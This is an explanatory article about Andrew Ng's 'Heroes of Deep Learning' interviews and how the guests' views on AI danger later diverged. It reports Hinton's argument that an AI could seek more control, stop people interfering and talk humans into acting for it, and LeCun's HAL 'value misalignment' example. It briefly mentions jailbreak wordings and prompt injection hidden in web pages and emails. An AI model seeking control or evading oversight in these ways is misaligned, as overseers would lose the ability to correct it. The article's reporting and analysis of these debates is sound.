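# Andrew Ng's "Heroes of Deep Learning" interviews and how the guests' views of AI danger later diverged

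## The series and the debate over AI danger when it was made

"Heroes of Deep Learning" is a series of nine video interviews in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng talks with prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Ng's company DeepLearning.AI released the interviews in 2017 and 2018.

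Ng was the founding lead of Google Brain, co-founded the online course platform Coursera in 2012, and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu until March 2017. That August, in *Announcing My New Deep Learning Specialization on Coursera*, Ng (2017) introduced a series of courses that he said would help people master deep learning, apply it and "perhaps even find a job in AI." Three of the five courses opened on 8 August, the day of the announcement, and the other two were due within weeks, according to Synced's *Andrew Ng Unveils Deeplearning.ai* (2017).

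The interviews were optional viewing in these courses, and the company also put them on YouTube. A Chinese learner's notes on the first course, *深度学习学习笔记* ("deep learning study notes"), include the heading "Heroes of Deep Learning (Optional)" and Ng's opening words. Ng wanted learners to meet the people who had invented the ideas in the course and to hear their advice on how to break into the field, do research or find a job.

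| Guest | Post at the time | Known for | Video released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto; Google Brain | Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks | By 11 August 2017 |
| Pieter Abbeel | University of California, Berkeley; OpenAI | Robots that learn by trial and error | By 11 August 2017 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | Generative adversarial networks, which produce new data resembling their training examples | By 11 August 2017 |
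| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal; head of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | Early neural networks for language | By 11 August 2017 |
| Yuanqing Lin | Head of Baidu Research | Computer vision; China's national deep learning laboratory | August 2017 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Director of AI, Tesla | A popular Stanford course on image recognition | By 11 August 2017 |
| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | Director of AI research, Apple; Carnegie Mellon University | Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network | By 11 August 2017 |
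| Yann LeCun | Head of AI research, Facebook; New York University | Convolutional networks, which specialise in images | By April 2018 |
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley; Oasis Labs | Deep learning combined with computer security | September 2018 |

The company's own blog is unreliable on the interviews' release dates. Its index page, *AI Heroes*, dates the Hinton post 25 August 2018 and the Goodfellow post 14 September 2018, but a blogger's list of links from 11 August 2017, *Deep Learning with Andrew Ng* (2017), already includes both interviews, along with those of Bengio, Abbeel, Salakhutdinov and Karpathy. The supercomputing news site insideHPC also published Goodfellow's video with a transcript that August, in *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017); it posted Lin's video as well. The blog's index dates its post on Lin August 2017, but the post mentions a departure from Baidu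 in January 2018, so someone must have revised it later.

The blog dates LeCun's interview to 4 April 2018, though remarks in the conversation suggest that Ng recorded it in about 2017. Song's interview appeared last, on 28 September 2018. Earlier that month, Analytics Vidhya (2018) counted eight guests, without Song. Most of the forecasts therefore date from mid-2017, and some are a year older than their blog dates suggest.

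Several of the ten people involved had taught or employed one another. Goodfellow discovered AI in Ng's introductory class at Stanford and later had Bengio as a doctoral adviser, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Heroes of Deep Learning* post on him. Abbeel was Ng's first doctoral student, according to TWIML AI's *Reinforcement Learning Deep Dive with Pieter Abbeel* (2017), and Lin joined Baidu's research laboratories while Ng ran them. Hinton supervised Salakhutdinov's doctorate, had LeCun as a postdoctoral researcher, and taught the Toronto class where Karpathy first encountered deep learning, according to DeepLearning.AI's posts on the three. Hinton and Ng, who disagreed in public in 2023, were both part of this group.

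### What deep learning could do in 2017

Researchers train most neural networks by backpropagation. The network produces an answer, and the training program measures how far that answer is from the right one. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

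Bengio called this "credit assignment" in a conversation with the writer Martin Ford, meaning that the method determines how units deep inside the network should change so that the whole network behaves properly. The conversation is the chapter *Yoshua Bengio* in Ford's interview collection *Architects of Intelligence* (2018).

Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs tagged with the name of the object in each. Behavioral cloning is supervised learning in which the system copies what humans did in the same situation. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of human drivers. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data that has no human-made labels. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with rewards for success, and suits games and robots.

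By 2017 supervised learning had produced most of the useful results. Bengio told Ford that the breakthrough in speech recognition came around 2010, in image recognition in 2012 and in machine translation in 2014 and 2015, and that Google Translate adopted the new methods in 2016. AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind to play the board game Go, was another surprise that year. Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, an article for The New Yorker, that people misidentified about 5 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and Google's network misidentified 4.8 per cent.

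Experts had often misjudged the speed of AI progress. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of basic research. Khatchadourian recounts that a month later Google announced a system that wrote captions. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Bengio, who also worked on captions, admitted to Ford that a year before those results he would have said they could not be achieved within a year.

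The limits of deep learning were just as clear. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, Ng told Garling (2015) that "deep learning algorithms are very good at one thing today," which was learning to map an input to an output. He expected that learning concepts would be hard. DeepMind's game-playing system had reached superhuman scores in three of the first seven Atari games it tried, but in 2015 it still lacked knowledge of the world and failed at long-range planning and at putting off a reward. Bengio listed similar limits in 2018. Supervised systems might need hundreds of millions of human-made labels, and they did not understand cause and effect, which people use to handle unfamiliar situations.

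Bengio also doubted that a computer could learn the meaning of words from large amounts of text unless something tied the sentences to images, objects or actions. Large language models, the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT, were later trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that humans can do, seemed far off to most of the field. Adversarial examples were a more immediate weakness. These are inputs altered so slightly that a person might not notice, but the change makes a trained model give the wrong output.

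### What Ng and three of the guests said elsewhere

DeepLearning.AI's *Heroes of Deep Learning* post on Hinton lists ten timestamped topics from the video, from his early interest in the brain to advice for beginners. The danger of AI is not among them, but that does not mean Hinton had no opinion on it or that the subject had not yet reached the field.

The debate over AI danger had arrived in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass human intelligence, and that humanity might cause its own extinction by building one carelessly. In this debate, extinction risk means the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans, and existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that people can no longer correct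 or stop. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and early in 2015 a meeting in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Khatchadourian found that most people who built AI systems were unpersuaded.

In an email to Garling, published on 2 February 2015, Ng called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown, arguing that software was becoming more intelligent without becoming sentient. Later that month, Ng made what became his trademark comparison in an interview with the website Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work "on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work "on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Both problems might become pressing in hundreds of years, he said, but no one could work on either productively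 now. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), a repost dated 27 February, shows that Ng had made the remark by then.

Asked whether sentient AI might exist in forty years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". He pointed to machine translation, where systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in a very different way. The interviewer remarked, fairly, that this did not answer the question. The example shows that machines learned less efficiently than people, but an inefficient learner may still become very capable, and the argument gives no basis for estimating when.

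Readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, criticized the comparison on two other grounds in a thread called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"). One commenter objected that people didn't have to believe the danger was close to worry about it, because with the timing uncertain they couldn't count on having enough time. Others disliked the word "evil", since the danger they had in mind was a program whose goals differ from what its makers value, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. Ng's defenders in the thread read him as saying only that he saw no problem he could usefully work on. One participant named LeCun, Bengio and Ng as the most serious of the researchers who at the time called the risk overhyped.

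Ng kept using the line, with small changes of wording, until the series began. He told a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a Quora answer, reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he referred to "evil superintelligence" instead of "killer robots" and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) recorded the comparison again in March 2017, five months before the series launched.

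Ng did worry about AI's effect on jobs. In 2015 he mentioned the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States to Garling and called for a serious conversation between government and business leaders. In January 2017 he told The Ringer (2017) that jobs were the real problem. By March he was arguing that talk of evil AI whitewashed job displacement.

Hinton was more pessimistic, but nearly as relaxed about timing. In 2015, Khatchadourian overheard him talking with Bostrom at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether that meant AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorize people. As for why he did the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".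 Khatchadourian took this as an echo of Robert Oppenheimer's remarks on the atomic bomb.

Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but that less intelligent things otherwise had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton was already making the core of the argument about loss of control that became his public cause eight years later. The date of 2070 kept the danger from being urgent. It was at least twenty years later than the median answer in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, which gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

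In 2018, Bengio was closer to Ng on extinction but far from him on regulation. Ford asked him about warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that a superintelligent AI might improve itself beyond control. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio replied. He said such scenarios did not fit the way researchers built AI and were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He acknowledged that things might be different in a few decades, and thought it fine for some people to study the question. He declined to guess when human-level AI would arrive, except to say that it would not be in the next few years.

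Bengio did worry about dangers that people would create with existing tools. He had signed a letter against a Korean university's apparent move towards autonomous weapons, and considered it wrong to let machines without moral understanding decide whether to kill someone or send someone back to prison. He feared political advertising that used AI to manipulate voters, biased data that reinforced discrimination, and face recognition, which a government could use to build "a Big Brother society in just a few years". He did not trust companies to police themselves, since their main aim was profit, and wanted governments and international bodies to act. He therefore already supported regulation before he came to believe that AI posed a risk of extinction and called for strict rules on it.

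LeCun had the most developed view of how an AI might go wrong. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 podcast interview, Lex Fridman asked him about HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to protect its mission. LeCun called HAL a case of "value misalignment" rather than evil. He said people give a machine an objective but leave out constraints such as not killing anyone, and the machine does damaging things to achieve it. LeCun readily accepted this mechanism, which the LessWrong commenters had found missing from Ng's talk of evil and sentience.

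LeCun thought the problem could be solved, because societies had long dealt with the same one. He described laws as objective functions for people, which penalize bad conduct and so change people's incentives, and he expected lawmaking and computer science eventually to merge on this point. For machines he proposed limits built in from the start, similar to the oath doctors take, and he would not have asked HAL to keep secrets or lie. The analogy with law is weak because fines work on people whom a court can reach, and Hinton's doubt in 2015 was about things more intelligent than whoever sets the rules. Hardwired limits would avoid the need for a court, but LeCun did not explain how to write them, and said the question was not really worth asking yet. Existing machines each did one thing and had no objective of their own, so until someone had an idea of how to design an autonomous one, he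 found the discussion "a little too abstract".

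## What the guests predicted and what they said about risk, 2017–2018

Ng asked most guests how they came to the field, how their thinking had changed and what a beginner should do, but he rarely asked for predictions. Guests made their predictions while explaining their work, so these are mostly about methods and include no dates.

### Learning without labels

Hinton told Ng that by the early 1990s he had decided that most human learning was unsupervised. This view influenced Ng, who put a lot of work into unsupervised learning in his first project at Google Brain. "I may have misled you," Hinton said, because supervised learning was what had worked over the previous ten years. Hinton still expected unsupervised learning to be crucial in the long run. Ng agreed, but added that hardly anyone knew how to do it.

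Salakhutdinov shared this hope for a practical reason. Companies held huge amounts of unlabeled data and paid people to annotate some of it, because they knew no other way to make progress. Around 2005, he and Hinton had successfully trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabeled data, since ordinary backpropagation would have taken months on the processors of the day. Once researchers had graphics chips, around 2009 and 2010, they found that backpropagation alone did as well or better. Salakhutdinov still recommended unsupervised learning to newcomers and hoped for a lot of progress "in the near future". Karpathy was less hopeful and said that its promise "has still not been delivered".

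The method that delivered it was one that Hinton mentioned in passing. Among the things that already worked, he included training a network "to predict the next thing in a series", where the next item serves as the label. Take a sentence from any book and hide everything after the fourth word. The fifth word is then the right answer, and nobody has to write a label. Developers train large language models this way, adjusting the weights to reduce

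loss = − sum over all positions of log P(next word | the words before it)

The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Models often predict pieces of words instead of whole words. OpenAI published its first GPT model, trained on this objective, in June 2018, less than a year after Hinton's interview came out.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov were therefore right about unlabeled data, and the progress came sooner than Hinton's "long run" suggests. But Hinton had classed next-item prediction as supervised learning, and when Ng pressed him for promising unsupervised methods, he named variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks instead. Salakhutdinov also picked out dialogue, answering questions about a text, and learning a new task from a few examples, all of which language models went on to do.

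Karpathy said he had been surprised that researchers could take a network trained on ImageNet, train it a little further on a different visual task, and beat systems designed for that task. Ng remarked that people talked less about this approach than about supervised learning, though it worked very well. Language models later relied on the same two steps, general training followed by a shorter round of specialized training.

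### Capsules, thoughts and the brain

Hinton's largest bet was on capsules. Each unit in an ordinary neural network produces a single number. A capsule groups several units so that their numbers together describe one instance of a feature, such as the position, orientation, color and brightness of a mouth.

Hinton called the way capsules combine "routing by agreement". If one capsule detects a possible mouth and another a possible nose, the network has to determine whether they belong to the same face. Each capsule uses its own measurements to predict the face's position, size and tilt. If the mouth and nose are in the right relation, the two predictions match, and the network joins them into a face. A match is strong evidence because it rarely happens by chance. With six properties that could each take ten values, two random predictions would match once in a million times.

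Hinton hoped that capsule networks would learn from far less data. Researchers usually trained a network to recognize an object from different angles by showing it the object from many angles. A capsule network would represent the object in coordinates, where a change of viewpoint is a simple matrix multiplication. Reviewers had rejected his papers on the subject. "I have this idea I really believe in, and nobody else believes it," he told Ng, and said he was used to being in that state.

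Those who doubted capsules were mostly right this time. Hinton and two colleagues published a capsule network in autumn 2017 that did well on handwritten digits, but capsules were slow and hard to scale to large photographs, and few developers adopted them. Researchers kept handling changes in viewpoint by adding data.

Hinton was more successful with his claim about thoughts. He argued that a thought is a big vector, a long list of numbers recording the activity of many neurons, and that it causes other vectors. Traditional AI researchers had assumed that a thought is a symbolic expression, something like a sentence in cleaned-up logic. Hinton thought this was as silly as supposing that people understand a scene in pixels. He believed the researchers had made this mistake because words go into a person and words come out, so they supposed that something like words must lie in between.

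Language models work roughly like this. They turn each word into a vector and transform the vectors layer by layer, which shows that a machine can handle language without symbolic logic, though it doesn't settle how people think. But Hinton's dismissal of strings of words was too sweeping. Since 2024 developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics. These models compute with vectors within each step but use text to carry results from one step to the next.

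He also thought that the brain learns by something close to backpropagation. If the method is as good as it seems, he argued, evolution would have found a way to implement it, given that it produced cells that can turn into "either eyeballs or teeth". He called neuroscientists' doubts "just silly". His candidates for the mechanism included an algorithm from 1987, devised with the psychologist James McClelland, that sends activity around a loop between input units and hidden units. Each connection changes according to

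change in weight ∝ activity of the sending unit × rate of change of the receiving unit

Both quantities are available at the connection, so the brain would not need a separate backward pass to carry error signals. Bengio was working on the same puzzle and credited a 2007 talk by Hinton. Neuroscientists have not confirmed any such mechanism, and by 2023 Hinton had come to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation.

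### Small experiments, large machines

Bengio thought the mistakes of existing systems suggested "a very superficial understanding of the world". He contrasted these systems with a two-year-old, who understands gravity, inertia and the difference between liquids and solids even though her parents never explained them. He wanted a computer to discover how a world works, even one as simple as a video game, by observing it and acting in it.

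Bengio preferred small problems because he could understand the failures and learn faster from experiments that took a few hours than from ones that took weeks. He expected that researchers would eventually train a huge model to capture common sense and general knowledge, but each attempt would take too long on the hardware of 2017. Engineers were building machines a thousand or a million times faster. He also liked not having to compete with Google, Facebook and Baidu, and said anyone could do this kind of basic research "in their garage".

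Companies with large computing budgets built the huge models within about three years. The models learned much everyday knowledge from text, without first exploring a simple world. Bengio was right that such models would come, but they did not come mainly from his small experiments.

He was more accurate about attention, a technique that his group had developed for machine translation. As the network writes each word of a translation, it gives every word of the original a weight, and then combines them:

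result = sum of (weight of each word × vector of that word), with weights that add up to 1

The network can thus use whichever part of the sentence matters at that moment. Bengio said that attention had changed his view of neural networks, because they could now "handle any kind of data structure" instead of only turning one vector into another. In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network built mainly from attention. Most large language models since then have been transformers.

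LeCun said little about the future, but he recalled an earlier forecast that was correct in the end but badly wrong about timing. At Bell Labs around 1990, he expected convolutional networks to spread steadily as computers got faster. Interest collapsed in the mid-1990s, and for six or seven years almost nobody worked on them. After a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition in 2012, interest grew faster than he expected. Karpathy also recalled a prediction that proved wrong. He once sorted a set of tiny photographs by hand, got about 6 per cent wrong, and guessed that machines would never get below about 10 per cent. By the time of the interview, he said, their error rate was down to 2 or 3 per cent.

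Lin's forecast was about business. He described a "positive loop" in which a product attracts users, their data improves the algorithms, and the better product attracts more users. He expected AI with a strong loop to improve very fast at some point, unlike laser technology, which he had studied earlier and which improved at a roughly steady rate. He thought a company should avoid any line of work where a rival had a stronger loop.

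The loop initially mattered less for language models than Lin's argument implied. They were trained mainly on text from the public internet, which a company could collect without having many users. OpenAI had no mass-market product before ChatGPT in 2022, yet it moved ahead of companies with search engines and hundreds of millions of users. The loop may matter more now that chatbots have large audiences.

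### Goodfellow's two futures for image generation

Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks after an argument with friends in a bar, and had a working version around midnight that night. The method trains one network to produce imitations, such as pictures of faces, and another to distinguish them from real examples. Each network improves in response to the other, which makes the training hard to balance.

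He told Ng that the method worked some of the time and was "more of an art than a science", much as deep learning had been ten years earlier. He was spending about 40 per cent of his time trying to make it stable. If researchers succeeded, he expected people to keep using it, with much better results. If they failed, he thought other generative models would replace it, and its main contribution would be to have shown what such models could do.

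Both outcomes in Goodfellow's forecast happened, one after the other. By 2019 researchers had made the networks stable enough to produce convincing photographs of people who did not exist. From about 2021 diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, overtook them for most image generation. The forecast was safe because it covered both success and failure, but Goodfellow was unusually calm about the possibility that his own invention would be replaced.

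### From trained networks to agents

Karpathy, who had just spent about a year and a half at OpenAI, expected the field to split. Applied AI would keep producing things like better image recognizers, while a separate line of work would aim at AGI, a network that "thinks and speaks and can do everything that a human can do".

Karpathy thought that many people were approaching AGI in the wrong way. They tried to build human abilities such as planning, experimenting and talking separately, then join the parts into a brain. Computer vision had made the same mistake when it treated recognizing people, scenes and objects as separate problems. He preferred to work from the start with a single network that was a complete agent. The question was then what objective to give it, so that adjusting the weights would produce intelligent behavior.

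Karpathy had written a short story about one possible approach to AI, in which companies simply scale up supervised learning. People remotely operate many robot bodies, and a network learns to imitate them. Other candidates included artificial evolution and mathematical theories of ideal learning. Karpathy said he thought he knew the correct approach but was "not willing to reveal it here".

The split he expected mostly did not happen, because the general models became the applied products. A company can now use one model to translate documents, write code and describe pictures. This supports his case for a single network over an assembly of parts, although developers still connect their models to search engines, stored notes and other programs. Robot makers have also adopted a version of the method in the short story, paying people to operate robots by remote control and training networks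 on the recordings.

Abbeel made perhaps the best forecast in the series. Ng asked how soon deep reinforcement learning would reach robots in the real world, and Abbeel answered by describing an office assistant. At first a person behind the scenes would do most of the work, while a program learned by behavioral cloning to copy that person and suggest replies. Once the program was fairly good, its developers would add reinforcement learning with "actual objectives": how quickly two people planned a meeting or booked a flight, and how happy they were with the result.

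Facebook was running a partly human assistant of this kind, called M, and closed it in January 2018. The training sequence lasted longer than the business. In early 2022 OpenAI described a method that it then adapted for ChatGPT:

1. The developers train a model to predict text.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to copy them. This is behavioral cloning.
3. People compare several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer.
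4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

In step 3, the second model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to people's choices:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Abbeel had the order of steps 2 and 4 right, but he did not mention the long first stage of predicting text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. He also wanted the rewards to measure both whether the assistant got the job done and whether people were pleased, whereas the scores in step 3 capture only what people prefer. Developers have since moved closer to his version by rewarding models for correct mathematical answers and for programs that pass their tests.

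He was most excited about having machines design the learning method itself. One program would alter a reinforcement learning program, check whether the altered version learned faster, and keep the change if it did. This takes a lot of computing power because each step of the search requires a complete training run. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a learning rule that was found by a search of this general kind and outperformed human-designed rules on Atari games.

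### What they said about danger

Abbeel also gave the transcripts' most detailed account of a safety problem. Some actions that a reinforcement learning system tries are harmful. If a company simply put such a system in a car, he said, the car would probably have many accidents "before it does anything useful". Ng pointed out that the system needs negative examples, and Abbeel agreed that it has to get some somehow, along with positive ones.

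As a self-driving car improves, it has fewer accidents to learn from. Abbeel estimated that human drivers have a bad accident perhaps once in three million miles. At that rate, a hundred test cars that each drove 100 miles a day would together have one about every 300 days, leaving the system very little to learn from just when its makers wanted it to become better than people. The danger of learning from accidents was one of his reasons for starting with behavioral cloning. Abbeel used "safety" to mean preventing harm while a machine learns, and he did not discuss machines that escape human control.

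Goodfellow was concerned with attackers. Computer security had dealt with people who trick a computer into running the wrong code or send messages under a false identity. He saw from adversarial examples that an attacker can make a trained model do something it shouldn't even when the code is correct and the sender of every message is known. He called this the beginning of a new field, "machine learning security", and wanted researchers to build in protection early because adding it to a finished system is very hard.

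Developers did not manage that with language models. They released chatbots to the public, then patched the gaps as users found wordings that got around the restrictions. Attackers also learned to hide instructions in web pages and emails that a model reads on someone's behalf. Goodfellow's distinction fits these attacks because the software runs as written and the model misbehaves anyway.

Goodfellow also mentioned wider social problems when he listed the choices open to a newcomer, which included making algorithms fair and spreading the benefits of AI widely without "social upheaval and trouble with loss of jobs". The transcript that insideHPC published attributes these lines to Ng, who did worry about jobs, but they belong to Goodfellow. They continue his sentence about choosing a path, and Ng's next question is about advice for beginners. The same transcript also attributes to Goodfellow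 a line in which Ng tells him that he had co-written a book.

Song talked mainly about security. DeepLearning.AI's post on Song lists segments on building resilient machine learning systems, defending them with a "consistency check", and AI and data privacy. In 2018, Song's group published one such check for programs that label every part of a picture. The program labels overlapping patches separately, and the check compares the labels where the patches overlap. The labels mostly agree in a normal picture but often conflict in one that an attacker has altered.

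Privacy is a problem because a network can memorize parts of its training data, as Song and colleagues showed the same year by extracting secrets such as credit card numbers from a trained model. Song's company, Oasis Labs, was working on smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically) that would keep users' data private. In *AI and Security* (2018), Song likewise paired privacy with protecting "the integrity of decisions made by deep learning". At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (2019), Song warned that attacks were growing in scale and sophistication and reaching power grids and banks. The problems remained in 2025, when Song gave the talk *Towards Building Safe and Secure AI*, subtitled "Lessons and Open Challenges".

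Karpathy had the clearest opportunity to discuss larger dangers. Ng said he knew that Karpathy had been thinking a lot about the long-term future of AI, and asked for his thoughts. Karpathy replied with the account of how to build AGI and did not mention risks. OpenAI's founders had set it up in 2015 partly out of concern about where advanced AI might lead, so he almost certainly knew about the subject. His central question was what objective to give a complete agent, but he asked only which objective would produce intelligence. The choice of objective is also the starting point of the "value misalignment" that LeCun described to Fridman in 2019.

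Ng did not ask Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Salakhutdinov or Lin about danger, and none of them raised it, though some touched on related subjects. Hinton agreed that the change under way was nearly on the scale of a second industrial revolution, then complained that university departments were slow to hire people who train networks. Bengio wanted machines to learn about causes and abstract ideas with as much autonomy as possible. Lin said that deep learning was booming in China in surveillance, search engines and online shopping. LeCun said that his favorite film as a boy had been *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he mentioned its space travel, human evolution and intelligent machines, but not HAL.

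## Hinton and Bengio raise the alarm and Ng asks why, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By early May, Bengio had signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and Hinton had resigned from Google after ten years there. Hinton became alarmed mostly from comparing these models with the brain, and Bengio from watching them do things he had thought were decades away.

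### Hinton's argument

The New York Times reported Hinton's resignation on 1 May. Two days later he explained it by video to EmTech Digital, a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he first cited his age, saying he was 75 and forgot things when he programmed. He had also changed his mind about digital intelligence, and wanted to talk about its dangers without worrying about the effect on Google. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he said the story that he left because Google was behaving badly was "more or less the opposite of the truth".

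In 2017 Hinton had told Ng that the brain learns by something close to backpropagation. By 2023 he thought that it probably does not, and that backpropagation might be the better method. He based this on how much knowledge models and brains store in their connections. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 had about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the model had perhaps a thousand times as much general knowledge as any one person. On those figures, each connection in the model holds about 100,000 times as much of that knowledge as a connection in the brain.

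The comparison covers only one kind of knowledge, since a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognize faces. It also leaves out the amount of training text. LeCun estimated that April that a person reading eight hours a day would need 22,000 years to read the text used to train such a model, and he took this as proof that the machines did not learn as people do. Both men could be right, since backpropagation may store more knowledge in each connection than the brain does but need far more examples.

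Hinton's second argument was about copying. Developers can run the same digital model on 10,000 machines and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights, and then all of them make the same change:

new weights = old weights + average of the changes proposed by all the copies

Every copy then has what any of them learned. Hinton told PBS that models can exchange trillions of bits a second this way, while people exchange only hundreds through sentences. This exchange works only because the copies are identical. Brains are wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another, and a physicist has to explain quantum mechanics slowly in words. Hinton compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million, and said the second would notice patterns the first could never see.

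This part of the argument described standard engineering, because developers already trained large models on many machines at once. But the sharing took place during training. The copies of ChatGPT that talked to the public in 2023 did not pass on what they learned from each conversation. Copying explains how a model can know so much, but it is less useful for predicting how well the model will reason.

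Hinton based his view of the models' reasoning on a few tests of his own. Google's PaLM had explained why his jokes were funny. He told GPT-4 that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. It advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. He put the models' reasoning at the level of a person with an IQ of 80 or 90. He compared chatbots to a chess program that picks moves by intuition without looking ahead, and said they would get much smarter once developers added the equivalent of looking ahead, which developers began to do in rough form in 2024.

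Hinton's estimate of the time left before AGI fell quickly. In March, while still at Google, he told CBS News that he had recently expected it in 20 to 50 years and now thought "20 years or less", as Futurism reported. In May he gave his earlier estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. His new estimate was five to 20 years, "but without much confidence", in a tweet quoted by The Next Web (2023).

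Hinton argued that a more intelligent machine could be dangerous because a useful system must be able to set its own subgoals. Someone who wants to fly to the United States has to get to an airport first, he said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He conceded that machines have no natural wish to survive or reproduce, because evolution did not make them, but a capable system would soon discover the subgoal "get more control" because it helps with almost any goal. The system might then conclude that the best course was to stop people from interfering. Keeping it away from physical equipment would not help if it could talk people into acting for it, much as a parent asks a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower and the child doesn't realize he could refuse both.

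The weak step in the argument is from "control would be useful" to "the system will seize it". A system whose goals included deferring to people would have a reason not to seize control, and Hinton allowed that with the right goals "maybe it'll all be okay". But he said nobody knew how to guarantee such goals, and he had no solution. He estimated that 99 per cent of the money went into developing AI and 1 per cent into studying its dangers, and he wanted a split closer to half and half.

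### What ChatGPT changed for Bengio

Bengio was listed first among the prominent signatories of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At that stage he worried mainly about what people would do with AI. In April he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that machines able to pass for human could manipulate voters, and that competition was pushing companies to abandon caution and openness. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

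Bengio's fear of losing control of AI developed over the following weeks as he read about AI safety. In August, he described how it happened in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks, probably through little more than additional computing power and more or better data. He had also been working for two years on a method that might supply what was still missing. If it or a rival method succeeded, human-level AI could be close.

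Bengio had expected it to take "decades to centuries" and now gave it 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. In June, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he had given the same range as a 95 per cent interval and his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years. The percentages evidently came from judgment rather than calculation. In July, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably known, while he and LeCun thought that machines still lacked parts of reasoning. He therefore shared LeCun's main scientific criticism of language models but disagreed with him about how long the gap would last.

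Bengio also asked why he had not worried sooner. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of AI, and understood the argument but had not applied it to his own career. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. Bengio also wrote that people want to think of their work as good, and so brush aside evidence that it may be destructive. Thinking about his grandson, then 20 months old, made it harder for him to ignore that evidence. He warned that bias could affect people on both sides of the debate, including himself.

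On 31 May the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies saying this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. Ng's newsletter, The Batch, repeated the claim in *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*. It had earlier headlined a story *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. Hinton, however, told the EmTech audience that he had admitted only to "maybe slight regrets" under pressure from a reporter, and that he did not think he had made any bad decisions in his research.

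### Rogue AI by design or by accident

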